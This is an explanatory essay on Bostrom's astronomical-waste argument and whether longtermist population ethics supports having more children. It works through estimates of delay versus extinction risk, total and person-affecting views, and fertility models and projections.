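# Bostrom's Astronomical Waste and the question of births today

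## Bostrom's 2003 argument about delay and extinction

Astronomical waste is the loss of good lives that are never lived because humanity settles space later than it could have. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, set out the idea in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), an article in the journal *Utilitas*. He estimated that every second of delay forfeits at least ten trillion possible human lives. He argued that anyone who cares about this loss should worry far more about humanity dying out before it settles space than about the delay.

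The article raises a question that Bostrom did not discuss. If a good life that is never lived counts as a loss, perhaps people today should have more children. Whether that follows depends partly on facts about population and partly on moral theory.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, for example under a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Pronatalism is the view that people or governments should act to raise the number of births. A person can hold either view without the other.

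A dispute about whether extra people make the world better underlies them. On the total view, an outcome is better the greater its sum of wellbeing, so adding a good life improves it even if nobody else gains. On a person-affecting view, acts matter because of how they affect people who exist or will exist anyway, and the number of people doesn't matter in itself. Failing to conceive a child who would have been happy is therefore a loss on the total view but not on a person-affecting view, since the child never exists to lose anything.

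In 2003, Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the cost of expanding into space late. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, later writers typically use the phrase to mean the cost of failing to expand, or of expanding badly.

### Counting the unlived lives

Bostrom's starting point is that stars are already burning through energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. To put a number on the loss he took the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and assumed that it holds about 10¹³ stars. A star with a planet-sized computer around it might yield 10⁴² operations per second, a figure he drew from an unpublished manuscript on such machines. A human brain needs roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second, or fewer. The sum is then short:

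10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per brain = 10³⁸ minds at a time

If each simulated life lasts about a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay means about 10²⁹ fewer lives, rounded up.

These would be digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers, if such beings are possible. For readers who doubt that they are, Bostrom gave a second estimate that counts only biological humans. He assumed that an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, slightly more than live on Earth today. Across 10¹³ stars, that makes 10²³ people, and over 10¹³ lives are lost for each second of delay.

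The two estimates differ by a factor of about 10¹⁵, but this hardly affects the argument, because Bostrom needed only the claim that the number is huge. He rejected a larger published figure of 10⁴⁶ lives per century because it assumed a use for all the energy now going to waste, which no known technology comes close to achieving. His own figures are more cautious, though he assumed ten billion people per star without basing that number on any engineering.

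Treating the lost lives as lost value assumes, among other things, that they would have been worth living. Bostrom called this a weak assumption, since most people think ordinary lives today are worth living and a civilisation able to fill a supercluster could surely provide tolerable conditions. But having the means to make life good doesn't guarantee that such a civilisation would use them.

The argument also requires that the value of lives add up, so that one person's happiness counts for no less because trillions of others are happy too. Bostrom allowed that someone might value diversity, think that each further billion people adds less of it, and still agree with him, as long as a significant part of what they value keeps growing with the number of people.

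The last assumption is that a life counts the same whenever it occurs. Bostrom thought the conclusion could survive some discounting, but how much depends heavily on when the benefits arrive. A steady discount of 1% a year shrinks a benefit ten thousand years away by a factor of around 10⁴³, so even 10³⁸ lives at that distance would count for less than one life today. The argument therefore needs a discount rate very close to zero, unless settlement begins soon. Most moral philosophers accept a zero rate for wellbeing, as opposed to money.

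### Why safety outranks speed

So far the argument favours haste. On the larger estimate, reaching the supercluster one second sooner would bring 10²⁹ more people into existence, and few charities could do as much good. But if the aim is to maximise the expected number of good lives, the chance of never reaching the stars also counts, and it matters far more than delay.

Bostrom reported that a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He did not write out the calculation, but he noted that galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled civilisation would last L years, a delay of d years loses roughly d/L of the total value, while an extra percentage point of probability that settlement happens at all adds at least one hundredth of it. The two balance when d = L/100, which is 10 million years if L is one billion.

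Human choices can realistically move the date of space settlement by years or decades. By the same measure, a ten-year delay loses as much expected value as a one-in-a-hundred-million drop in the probability of survival. Bostrom concluded that for a standard utilitarian, who holds the total view, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord used cosmology to reach a similar estimate of how much delay a reduction in extinction risk is worth. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, about three galaxies a year move beyond the reach of anything that could set out from Earth. That is one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe each year, so losing 1% takes about 50 million years. By this measure, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 50 million years,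 five times Bostrom's minimum.

Bostrom counted the energy that goes unused in one supercluster while nobody is there to use it, whereas Ord counted the territory that recedes permanently out of reach. Adding both losses together, with L still at a billion years, would lower the break-even delay to around 8 million years, which doesn't change the argument. Ord's figure rests on the standard cosmological model and would need to be recalculated if the expansion of space stopped accelerating. The loss is also no longer small for very long delays, since a delay of a billion years would put about a fifth of the reachable universe out of range.

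### If only existing people count

The argument so far depends on the total view. Bostrom also asked what a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should do, and the answer is less straightforward.

On that view, the lives that extinction would prevent don't count. Extinction is bad because it would shorten the lives of the people already alive, who numbered six billion in 2003, by perhaps 40 years each. Bostrom considered this one of several very important problems, in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease.

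He then added a complication. Some people now alive might survive to enjoy the settlement of space, if medicine learned to halt ageing or if technology advanced very suddenly. Given how badly people forecast technology, he thought it unwarranted to put the chance below about 1%. The prize for those individuals could be billions of years of life with greatly expanded powers, and even a 1% chance of it might outweigh everything else at stake for them. That assumes extra life and capacity stay valuable in a way that extra money does not. (Bill Gates, he remarked, does not seem dramatically happier than people of much more modest means.)

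If all this is right, speed regains much of its importance, because the people alive today have to survive, not just the species, and many of them die during each year of delay. A total utilitarian should choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed, but a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk that these people die in a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age while waiting.

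Bostrom has since worked out this second version in detail. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. In his simplest model people can expect 40 more years of life without it. With it, rejuvenation medicine holds everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If launching the technology carries a probability x of killing everybody at once, then launching raises life expectancy when

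(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold is sensitive to the size of the prize. If the technology added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, it would fall to 33%.

Because people can choose how long to wait, the fuller models let the risk fall during the delay. If the initial risk is 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If the initial risk is 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years. Discounting the future lengthens some of these waits, and giving priority to the worst off shortens them, because the old and the sick have the least time left.

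In the 2003 article, a one-percentage-point gain in safety justified a delay of ten million years, whereas in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* people accept double-digit risks of extinction to avoid waiting another decade. The results differ because Bostrom has changed whose lives he counts. He has not changed his mind about the arithmetic, and in a footnote he still cites the earlier article for the point that very long delays can be best from an impersonal standpoint. He left the impersonal analysis of superintelligence for later work, which he wrote in his opening note to the paper's forum version "might never get done".

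The paper has drawn fierce criticism. The mathematician Olle Häggström read it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom wrote that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. The analysis does show that the 2003 argument's ranking of safety far above speed depends on the total view and does not carry over to a person-affecting view.

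### What faster progress would change

Even on the total view, "sooner" can mean several things. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the future as a curve. Its height in any year is the value of human life that year, and the area under it is the value of the whole future. He compares four ways to alter the curve. In the table, T is how long humanity lasts, and the formulas for advancements and speed-ups are approximations for small changes.

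| Change | Effect on the curve | Change in total value |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Every stage arrives d years sooner | (final value − present value) × d |
| Speed-up | Progress runs g times as fast from now on | (final value − average value) × (1 − 1/g) × T |
| Gain | Every future year improves by a fixed amount a | a × T |
| Enhancement | Every future year improves by a factor g | (g − 1) × average value × T |

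The first two rows assume that humanity's end date does not change. The same formula applies to lowering near-term extinction risk as to an enhancement. If the chance of survival rises from 80% to 81%, the expected value of the whole future is multiplied by 81/80, an increase of 1.25%.

The formula for an advancement is the only one that does not include T. Making the future a thousand times longer therefore multiplies the value of survival by a thousand but leaves the value of arriving a year early unchanged. Ord estimates that if humanity would last a million years, a one-year advancement is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the odds of survival, which looks much easier to achieve. Ord thus reaches Bostrom's conclusion without needing to estimate how many people a star can support.

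On some theories of population ethics, Ord notes, raising the number of people alive at every future time by a fixed proportion would also count as an enhancement. Most candidates for enhancements fail the "every future time" condition because they would have come about later anyway, so the improvement is only temporary. Extinction easily meets this condition, since nothing that happens later can undo it.

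The table also leaves out a difficulty about end dates, which Ord discusses in his June 2024 essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress*. He imagines a burst of activity that puts science, the economy and moral norms one year ahead of schedule. If humanity ends on a fixed date, because the sun burns out or an asteroid arrives, the burst replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final, perhaps far higher, quality. But if humanity ends through something that progress itself brings on, such as a weapon that is easy to build once invented, the end also comes a year sooner. Humanity then has the same future minus one year at the start, so its total value is lower.

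Ord does not say which kind of ending is more likely. He observes that natural disasters carry less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction per century, while human inventions appear to be adding larger dangers. He suggests pushing some kinds of progress ahead of others.

This may damage the case for speed less than it first appears to, at least for someone who accepts Bostrom's numbers. Ord calculates that if final years are ten times as good as present ones, advancing progress is good in expectation so long as there is more than a 10% chance that the end date is independent of it. A settled supercluster would hold some ten trillion times the present population, and at that ratio almost any chance of independence would be enough. Ord also classes Bostrom's case as a temporary advancement, which brings forward the growth of civilisation without changing when the stars finally dim, so the worry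 about end dates does not apply. The remaining worry is that haste could make a catastrophe more likely, which is a reason to put safety first.

### Risk in one century and risk in all of them

A more damaging objection concerns the value of safety, the other side of the comparison. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) criticized a calculation that Bostrom published in 2013. Bostrom imagined a population of one billion on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Even cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 10⁸ lives in expectation.

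Thorstad, a philosopher, replied that the cut is far from trivial. The risk is cumulative, meaning the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in the billion years. If the risk in each century is r, humanity survives N centuries with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. A billion years is ten million centuries, and the chance of surviving that long reaches even one in a hundred million only if r is below roughly two in a million. Many longtermists put the risk for this century at 15 to 20%, about a hundred thousand times higher. The risk would also have to stay that low in every century, and most of those centuries are far beyond the influence of anyone alive now.

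The same reasoning applies to Bostrom's 2003 trade-off between safety and delay. He calculated the ten-million-year delay as 1% of a billion-year future. If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, humanity can expect only about four more centuries. Raising the odds of surviving this century from 80% to 81% then adds 1.25% to those four centuries, or five years. A percentage point of safety would therefore justify a delay of about five years, and safety would no longer have overwhelming priority over speed.

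Bostrom's ranking can be defended by assuming that the danger is temporary. Longtermists often hold that risk is high now but will soon drop to a very low level and stay there, a claim known as the Time of Perils Hypothesis. Thorstad doubts it, and argues that the case for reducing existential risk depends on it more than its defenders admit. Critics have disputed his paper, for example in the forum essay *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Defenders do not need to be confident in the hypothesis, because a weaker form of the argument needs only a modest probability of a very long and very safe future. A 1% chance that humanity reaches lasting safety and survives a billion years still gives an expected future of ten million years, enough to make extinction matter enormously. Thorstad also objects that having room for a vast number of people does not mean that so many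 will ever be born.

Bostrom's article counts the lives that could exist around other stars once people, or their digital successors, have settled there. It never mentions birth rates, and it comes closest to the question of births today in a footnote remarking that what we do now affects which people later exist. It also does not estimate how one more child born on Earth would change the date or probability of settlement.

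## What moral theory says about extra births today

On the total view, one extra birth today could change the value of the future in four ways. The child's own life adds value if it goes well. The child may grow up to do work that brings space settlement forward. The child's actions may also raise or lower the risk of extinction. And the child may have descendants, which would make every later generation larger.

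A child's birth changes total wellbeing by the child's own wellbeing minus any loss to other people. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023) point out in the textbook chapter *Population Ethics* that on a planet with limited resources, one more person may lower everyone else's quality of life enough to reduce the total. They write that whether the world has reached that size is an open empirical question. So the total view doesn't automatically favour the largest possible population.

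### How large the effects might be

Bostrom did not estimate the other three effects, but his figures allow a rough calculation. The calculation below is this report's own illustration, not a forecast.

Suppose the child works for 40 years in a world of 8 billion people, and that progress towards settlement is proportional to the number of people. The extra person then brings settlement forward by

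40 years ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁹ years, or about 0.16 seconds

If an extra birth brings space colonization forward by 5 × 10⁻⁹ years, it makes room for over a trillion extra lives, at 10¹³ lives per second. Taken alone, this gain looks like an overwhelming reason to have a child, but it would be cancelled if the child's life raised the probability of extinction by 5 × 10⁻¹⁸. This figure follows from Bostrom's exchange rate, which equates one percentage point of extinction risk with ten million years of delay. One year of delay is then equivalent to a 10⁻⁹ probability of extinction, and multiplying that by 5 × 10⁻⁹ years gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁸.

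Nobody can measure a change in extinction risk as small as the break-even figure. If the risk of extinction this century is 1%, and everyone alive is equally responsible for it, each person's share is 1.25 × 10⁻¹², which is 250,000 times the break-even figure. Someone who makes humanity slightly safer, perhaps by helping to contain a pandemic, could reduce the risk by as much. So whether the birth is good or bad for the far future depends on its effect on risk, and the date of settlement hardly matters. The assumption that progress is proportional to headcount is crude, but even if the extra person sped up settlement a thousand times as much, an equal share of the risk would still be 250 times the new break-even figure.

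The comparison is closer if extinction risk stays at 20% in every century, the case in which a percentage point of safety is worth only five years of delay. The 0.16 seconds are then worth as much as a reduction of about 10⁻¹¹ in the probability of extinction, while one person's share of a 20% risk is 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹. But humanity's expected future would also be too short for either speed or safety to have astronomical stakes.

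An extra birth could affect later generations much more than it affects settlement, or not at all. If resources eventually cap the population, it will reach the same size with or without the extra birth. Bostrom's estimates assume such a cap, since they do not depend on how many people set out from Earth.

If the increase instead persists in proportion, every later generation is larger by one part in 8 billion, and the value of the whole future rises by the same fraction. If survival is otherwise close to certain, that gain is worth as much as cutting the probability of extinction by 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 25 million times the value of the earlier settlement. It is also a hundred times one person's share of a 1% extinction risk, so the extra birth would be good on balance unless the child was about a hundred times as dangerous as the average person. The far-future case for births therefore depends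 heavily on whether changes in population persist, a demographic question.

### The person-affecting answer

None of this arithmetic matters on a person-affecting view, for a reason Bostrom gave in footnote 14 of the 2003 article. He allowed that a future person's wellbeing could count in principle, since it does not matter when someone lives. But almost any action with a large effect on the future also changes who is conceived, because a different sperm fertilises a different egg. Two competing policies therefore lead to different sets of people, and neither makes any particular future person better off. Bostrom wrote that our actions may affect which people come to exist, but that on this view such results "provide no general moral reasons for action". He made an exception for fetuses and fertilised eggs, which may become persons whose lives our present actions influence.

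So neither the child's own happy life nor the trillion lives in the example is a reason to have the child. The birth can still matter because it affects people who exist anyway, such as the parents, or pensioners who will rely on the next generation of workers.

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Philosophers call this the intuition of neutrality. Many who share it also think that creating a miserable person is wrong. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick, 2014) defends both views, arguing that we have a strong moral reason not to create a life that would foreseeably not be worth living, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would be worth living.

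### MacAskill's case for adding good lives

The philosopher William MacAskill rejects neutrality in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the best-known defence of longtermism. One of his arguments starts from the same fact as Bostrom's footnote. A serious climate policy would change who is born for centuries. If it makes no difference which happy people exist, a policy that leads to flourishing generations seems no better than one that leads to barely contented generations, since no particular person is better off under it. MacAskill treats this as a reason to give up neutrality, while Bostrom only states the consequence in his footnote.

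In another argument, a woman could conceive a child now who would suffer from migraines, wait and conceive a different child who would not, or have no child. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, then having one is exactly as good as having the other, but it seems clearly better to wait.

A defender of neutrality can answer that if she is going to have a child, she should wait and have the one without migraines, but that she has no reason to have a child at all. This avoids the contradiction, but it also means that a world full of wonderful lives is not better than an empty one, which Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill find very hard to accept. Someone who feels no pull towards filling an empty world will find this less troubling. Carlsmith (2021), in *Making happy people is good. Just ask the golden rule*, focuses instead on the person who would be created. He thinks that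 giving someone a wonderful life does something worthwhile for them, and he treats how to weigh this against other considerations as a separate and harder question.

MacAskill finally adopts a view slightly different from the total view. In a review for a philosophy journal, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Plant (2023) reports that MacAskill sets a "low but positive critical level" of wellbeing and counts only the wellbeing a life contains above it. A life barely worth living would then make the world slightly worse. Plant complains that MacAskill defends the total view in about four pages although many philosophers reject it outright. They do so largely because it implies the "repugnant conclusion" that, however happy a population is, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

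Richard Yetter Chappell gives a good reply to this objection in *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023). He points out that the same puzzle arises within a single life, where enough mildly pleasant moments might add up to more than a few superb ones. Nobody concludes from this that extra good moments are worthless. Whatever principle limits the trade-off within a life might also limit it between lives, so denying that new lives have value doesn't solve the problem.

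Vinding objects in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* that MacAskill never asks in the chapter whether happy lives can make up for miserable ones. Anyone applying MacAskill's view to births today needs an answer, because no parent can guarantee that a child's life will go well, and a policy that adds millions of births will certainly add some terrible lives.

MacAskill concludes that having children can do good, because they grow up to pay taxes, build infrastructure and champion new ideas about how to live, and because a sufficiently good life is also good for the child. In *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*, Schliesser (2023) quotes these passages and reads MacAskill's book as an argument for having more children. But MacAskill treats the decision as personal and says governments should not limit contraception or ban abortion.

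In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, William MacAskill said that people who avoid having children because of carbon emissions consider the harms but not the benefits. But he also said that a very good fertility programme might raise the world population by 10%, whereas extinction would mean the loss of trillions upon trillions of lives. How many people should be alive today therefore depends mainly on how their number affects humanity's long-term prospects. In the illustration above, 10% more people working for 40 years would bring settlement forward by four years, and a rise in extinction risk of four in a billion would cancel the gain.

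### Objections from harm and from uncertainty

In *Effective Altruists Need Not Be Pronatalist Longtermists*, the philosopher Tina Rulli (2024) attributes to MacAskill a position she calls "pronatalist longtermism". His argument, as she reads it, is that we should ensure a very well-populated future because it will probably contain more good than bad. She objects that this leaves out moral considerations most people would endorse. She proposes instead a "critical benefit theory", which supports preventing and relieving serious harm to the generations that will actually exist, without an intensive effort to increase their numbers. For example, cleaning up a poisoned river that future people will drink from relieves a harm, while conceiving a happy child does not.

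The priority Rulli gives to serious harm is plausible, but it doesn't require neutrality about happy lives. Chappell describes a middle position in which we have strong reasons to care about people who exist anyway and weaker reasons to create good lives. On this view, a couple could reasonably put the needs of their existing children, or of strangers, ahead of having another baby. The weaker reasons could still add up to a great deal when the alternative is extinction. Complete neutrality has the strange consequence, as Chappell notes, that a good enough party for everyone now alive could more than make up for the loss of all future generations. Rulli's label fits MacAskill's hopes for the distant future better than his view of births today, since he told Cowen that the focus should be overwhelmingly on the future population.

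A second objection is that future people matter but we cannot know how to help them. In a 2024 talk published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, the sociologist James Hughes proposed discounting future benefits to account for our ignorance. Technology, values and even the kinds of beings that exist may change beyond recognition, so he lowers the weight of future benefits steadily until it reaches zero in 2100. Counting only people now alive, he finds that an action that produces its benefit by 2035 is worth six times as much as one that produces the same benefit in 2080. Including the children likely to be born this century lowers the ratio to four. He acknowledges that these results depend mostly on the assumption of total ignorance by 2100.

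Since settlement would presumably come after 2100, the discount removes almost all of the astronomical case for births. Hughes still favours having more children, for economic reasons that don't depend on the far future. He argues that people alive today, and those born later this century, will probably be better off if populations age and shrink more slowly. His position, which he calls progressive pronatalism, combines generous financial help for parents with no restriction on reproductive choice.

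His discount seems too steep as a general rule. In Preposterous Universe's *William MacAskill on Maximizing Good in the Present and Future*, MacAskill imagines seeing something in a pond that is probably a drowning child but could be a buoy. The right response is to wade in. Uncertainty lowers the expected benefit but does not eliminate it, and there is no obvious reason why the expected benefit should fall to zero in 2100.

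However, the pond case helps the argument for preventing extinction much more than the argument for births. Wading in can save a child and only gets a suit wet, whereas an extra person may raise or lower the risk of extinction, and nobody knows which. MacAskill also said in the same conversation that he would have worked on something else if his case depended on minute probabilities of enormous value. He compared the risks that concern him to the risk of dying in a car crash. One birth changes the chance of extinction far too little for that comparison, so Hughes's doubts are well founded on this point.

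### From a better outcome to a duty

If MacAskill is right that adding good lives makes the world better, it still doesn't follow that anyone has a duty to have children. Even Narveson, who coined the neutrality slogan, now separates these claims. In *Population and Having Children Now* (2017), he denies that people have any general obligation to promote happiness by having children. On his view, they have children if they want them, can afford them and can offer them decent prospects. But he also says that a happy life is good in itself, and that this is a reason, so far as it goes, to bring it about.

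Chappell's essay *The No Duty No Good Fallacy* argues that having a child can be good and still go beyond what morality requires. It responds to people who often argue that creating happy lives cannot be good because a duty to have as many children as possible would be absurd. Chappell compares this to arguing that saving dialysis patients cannot be good because nobody has to give up a kidney. The patients matter, but giving up a kidney is too much to demand. Pregnancy is arguably more demanding than donating a kidney, and raising a child takes decades.

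A duty to have children follows from "more good lives would be better" only if people must bring about the better outcome even at very great personal sacrifice. That premise would also require most people in rich countries to give away much of what they own. In addition, having a child would have to do more good than anything else the parents could do with the same time and money. The forum post *Having children is not the most effective way to improve the world* estimates that donating $10,000 for malaria nets adds about two children to the world by preventing deaths. Raising a child usually costs far more than that. The comparison assumes that saving a child adds about as much value as creating one, which someone who holds the total view can readily accept.

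An argument for coercion would need further premises. Even if people have a duty to have children, the state may have no right to enforce it, and forcing people to bear children would violate their control over their own bodies. A coercive policy would also have to work, do less harm than it prevented, and achieve something that voluntary measures could not. In Conversations with Tyler, Cowen pressed MacAskill on whether anyone who accepts subsidies for births must also accept a tax on not having children. MacAskill agreed that subsidies seem fine. He replied that giving to charity also makes the world better, but locking up people who don't give could easily be very bad. Cowen has a point about money, since childless taxpayers help pay for any child benefit, but that point doesn't justify banning abortion, which MacAskill was arguing against.

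Despite the rejection of such bans, Schliesser worries that a government could leave contraception and abortion legal and still favour births among the groups it considers most desirable. The total view gives no extra weight to a good life because of the child's group. But MacAskill's appeal to taxes and new ideas gives people a basis for ranking births by expected contribution, and the total view alone doesn't rule out acting on such a ranking. Schliesser offers no evidence that MacAskill wants this.

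An academic critic raised a related worry in the comments on *The No Duty No Good Fallacy*. The critic said that longtermism is troubling even if it implies no duty to have children, because it is a view about society's priorities and would encourage people to see having children as morally good. Moralised views of procreation have long played a part in the subordination of women. Chappell agreed that people should see having children as a good thing to do, like adoption or donating a kidney, but insisted that the decision should be entirely up to the individual. He thought the history was a reason to reject the oppressive policies, but not the claim that happy lives are good. His reply answers the charge of bad logic but doesn't address how much pressure women would face if governments or a large movement began to promote that claim.

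## What population models and birth-rate projections show

The usual argument for ranking extinction as worse than every other disaster relies on an assumption about birth rates. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. He argued that the difference between the two is far greater than the difference between the 99% catastrophe and no catastrophe, because only extinction prevents all later generations. That is true if the surviving 1% eventually repopulate the world. The general form of this idea, the recovery assumption, is that population returns to its former path after any change short of extinction.

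The assumption that a population makes up for any loss is a problem for anyone who hopes to justify births by their effect on the far future, because such a population would presumably offset any addition too.

Alexandrie and Eden's *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (working paper 2023, book chapter 2025) checked the assumption against three standard models of how people decide how many children to have. Only one clearly supports it.

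### When a loss of people is permanent

The long-term value ratio is the share of all present and future lives lost in an event, divided by the share of present lives lost in it. In an extinction, both shares are 100%, so the ratio is 1. A plague that killed 10% of the people now alive, but cut the total of present and future lives by only 1% because the population grew back, would have a ratio of 0.1.

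Alexandrie and Eden use the ratio to work out where a longtermist's money does most good. They suppose that governments care only about people now alive, and that they have spread their safety budgets so that the last dollar saves the same number of present lives whichever danger it goes to. If that dollar lowers a disaster's probability by p, and the disaster would kill a share u of living people, then p × u is the same for every danger. A longtermist cares about w, the share of all lives lost, so to a longtermist the dollar is worth

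p × w = (p × u) × (w ÷ u)

Because p × u is constant, the comparison depends only on the ratio w ÷ u. Real governments don't behave this consistently, and the formula fails for any danger on which they spend nothing, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The ratio is more convincing as a measure of how far losses persist than as a guide to spending.

In the simplest of the three models, couples aim for the number of children that people around them think normal, whatever their wages. If half of humanity died, the survivors would each have as many children as before, and every later generation would be half the size it would have been. The ratio is 1 for disasters of every size. By the same logic, an extra birth would make every later generation slightly larger.

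In the Malthusian model, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, natural resources cap the population. A disaster that kills half the people leaves twice as much land for each survivor. Survivors grow richer and have more children until the population reaches its cap again. The recovery assumption therefore holds, and an extra birth has no lasting effect. But even in this model, preventing extinction competes as a priority with saving farmland from permanent destruction, which also has a lasting effect because it keeps the cap higher.

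The third model, which the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker developed in the 1980s, has no fixed resource limit. In it, parents value their own consumption, the number of their children and how well those children live. When a disaster kills workers but spares machines and buildings, wages rise. People can then afford more children, but each hour spent on a child costs more in lost pay. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

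Alexandrie and Eden ran the Barro-Becker model with standard values, including a cost of 16% of a parent's working time per child. After a loss of less than about 13% of the population, the eventual shortfall is proportionally smaller than the initial one. Above 13%, the lost-pay effect dominates and the eventual shortfall is proportionally larger. According to a forum summary of the published chapter, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, the ratio of eventual to initial shortfall peaks at just under 2.4, for a loss of about 35%. Such a loss would eventually leave the population more than 80% smaller than it would have been. The Black Death killed a comparable share of Europeans and raised wages, but Europe's population grew back, though in an economy much closer to the one Malthus described. Alexandrie and Eden caution readers to conclude only that such amplification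 is possible.

If small additions to the population behave like small losses, the effect of an extra birth partly fades in the Barro-Becker model. The effect disappears in the Malthusian model and lasts in the third. But fertility has fallen as incomes have risen, the opposite of what the Malthusian model predicts. Alexandrie and Eden allow that resources might one day limit population again, if evolution favours larger families or if an economy of machines runs short of energy or land.

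Another result doesn't depend on calibrating the model. Suppose a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the capital (factories, buildings and equipment). Each survivor has as much capital as before, so wages and family size don't change. The population stays at half what it would otherwise have been, and the ratio is 1. Alexandrie notes in a later summary that this holds even in the Malthusian model if the disaster destroys natural resources in the same proportion. The result assumes that a smaller population invents things just as fast.

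### Saving a life for $45,000

To show that such permanent effects might be for sale, Alexandrie and Eden designed a package that saves a life and adds one person's share of capital. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that malaria nets save a life for about $5,000. World output is about $12,000 per person, and roughly a third of that, $4,000, is income from capital. If capital has to earn 10% a year, half as interest and half to cover wear, then

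$4,000 ÷ 0.10 = $40,000 of capital per person

and the whole package costs $45,000. A gift of $100 therefore pays for about 0.0022 of a life. In a world of 8 billion people, with 10²⁴ lives still to come, a permanent proportional increase of that size adds

0.0022 ÷ (8 × 10⁹) × 10²⁴ = 2.75 × 10¹¹ future lives

Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whose estimate of 10²⁴ is used here, had calculated that $100 spent on preventing pandemics saves 2 × 10⁸ lives in expectation, and that $100 spent on detecting asteroids saves 300,000. The package appears to be about a thousand times as cost-effective as pandemic prevention.

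Alexandrie and Eden don't claim this number is correct. It requires the Barro-Becker model to hold for as long as humanity lasts, even if people clone themselves or upload their minds to computers. The capital also has to come from money that people would otherwise have consumed and go to the families whose lives the nets saved, which may be politically impractical.

The example also concerns people who already exist, not births, and eight-ninths of the money buys capital. A baby born without a matching $40,000 leaves slightly less capital per person, and the three models give different results for that kind of change.

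The forum summary also objects to scoring disasters one by one. Spending on pandemic preparedness makes mild, terrible and extinction-level epidemics all less likely, so nobody can buy protection against a 35% loss alone. Money meant to prevent extinction also goes partly towards preventing small disasters, so extinction doesn't regain its special status just because most disasters are small and small losses have ratios below 1. This overlap narrows the differences between causes without showing which is best.

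### If low birth rates last

Estimates like 10²⁴ usually start from how many people could be supported and for how long. Thorstad objects that the population may never reach that capacity, even in Bostrom's scenario of one billion people on Earth, which Bostrom called conservative. Thorstad says standard demographic models give a significant chance that the population will fall well below one billion.

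Geruso and Spears (2023) quantify this possibility in *With a Whimper*, a draft that Oxford University Press published in 2025 as *Depopulation and Longtermism*. They start from a diagram in MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* in which each stick figure represents ten billion future people. A full version would need five million figures, but they calculate that three would be enough if the world settles at the 2020 US birth rate.

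The calculation depends on replacement fertility, the average number of children per woman at which each generation is as large as the last. It is slightly above two because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls and a few children die before adulthood. The world average was about five children per woman in 1950. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think it has probably now dropped below replacement for the first time, according to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that they expect the world population to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the United Nations projects.

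Geruso and Spears follow the UN's central projection to 2100 and then assume every country gradually moves to 1.66 children per woman, the American rate. Fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. Births would fall from around 140 million in 2022 to under 20 million a year by 2345 and under 10 million by 2445. Other low rates also lead to fewer than 10 million births a year, by 2280 at 1.2 children per woman, as in East Asia today, and by 2660 at 1.8. These figures are the consequences of a birth rate that about a third of humanity is already below, not forecasts.

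These figures greatly change the value of an extra birth. At 1.66 births per woman, each generation is about 80% as large as the last, so one extra child leads on average to 0.8 extra births in the next generation, 0.64 in the one after, and about five in total, including the child. In the $45,000 calculation, by contrast, each person alive today accounts for more than 10¹⁴ future lives.

A birth in 2026 has astronomical consequences through its descendants only if humanity lasts for an immense time at a size that still depends on how many people were alive in 2026. If the population grows until it runs out of room, the Malthusian model applies and the effect of the extra birth disappears. The effect could last if custom held every later generation at exactly replacement fertility, but none of the evidence on birth rates suggests such a custom.

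In the countries with reliable records, fertility has fallen below two children per woman and kept falling. In the draft, Geruso and Spears count 27 countries where completed fertility, the number of children women have had by the end of their childbearing years, has fallen below 1.9. In none of them has it since risen above 2. *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2026) reports that their newer article counts 24 countries, none of which has returned to 2.1.

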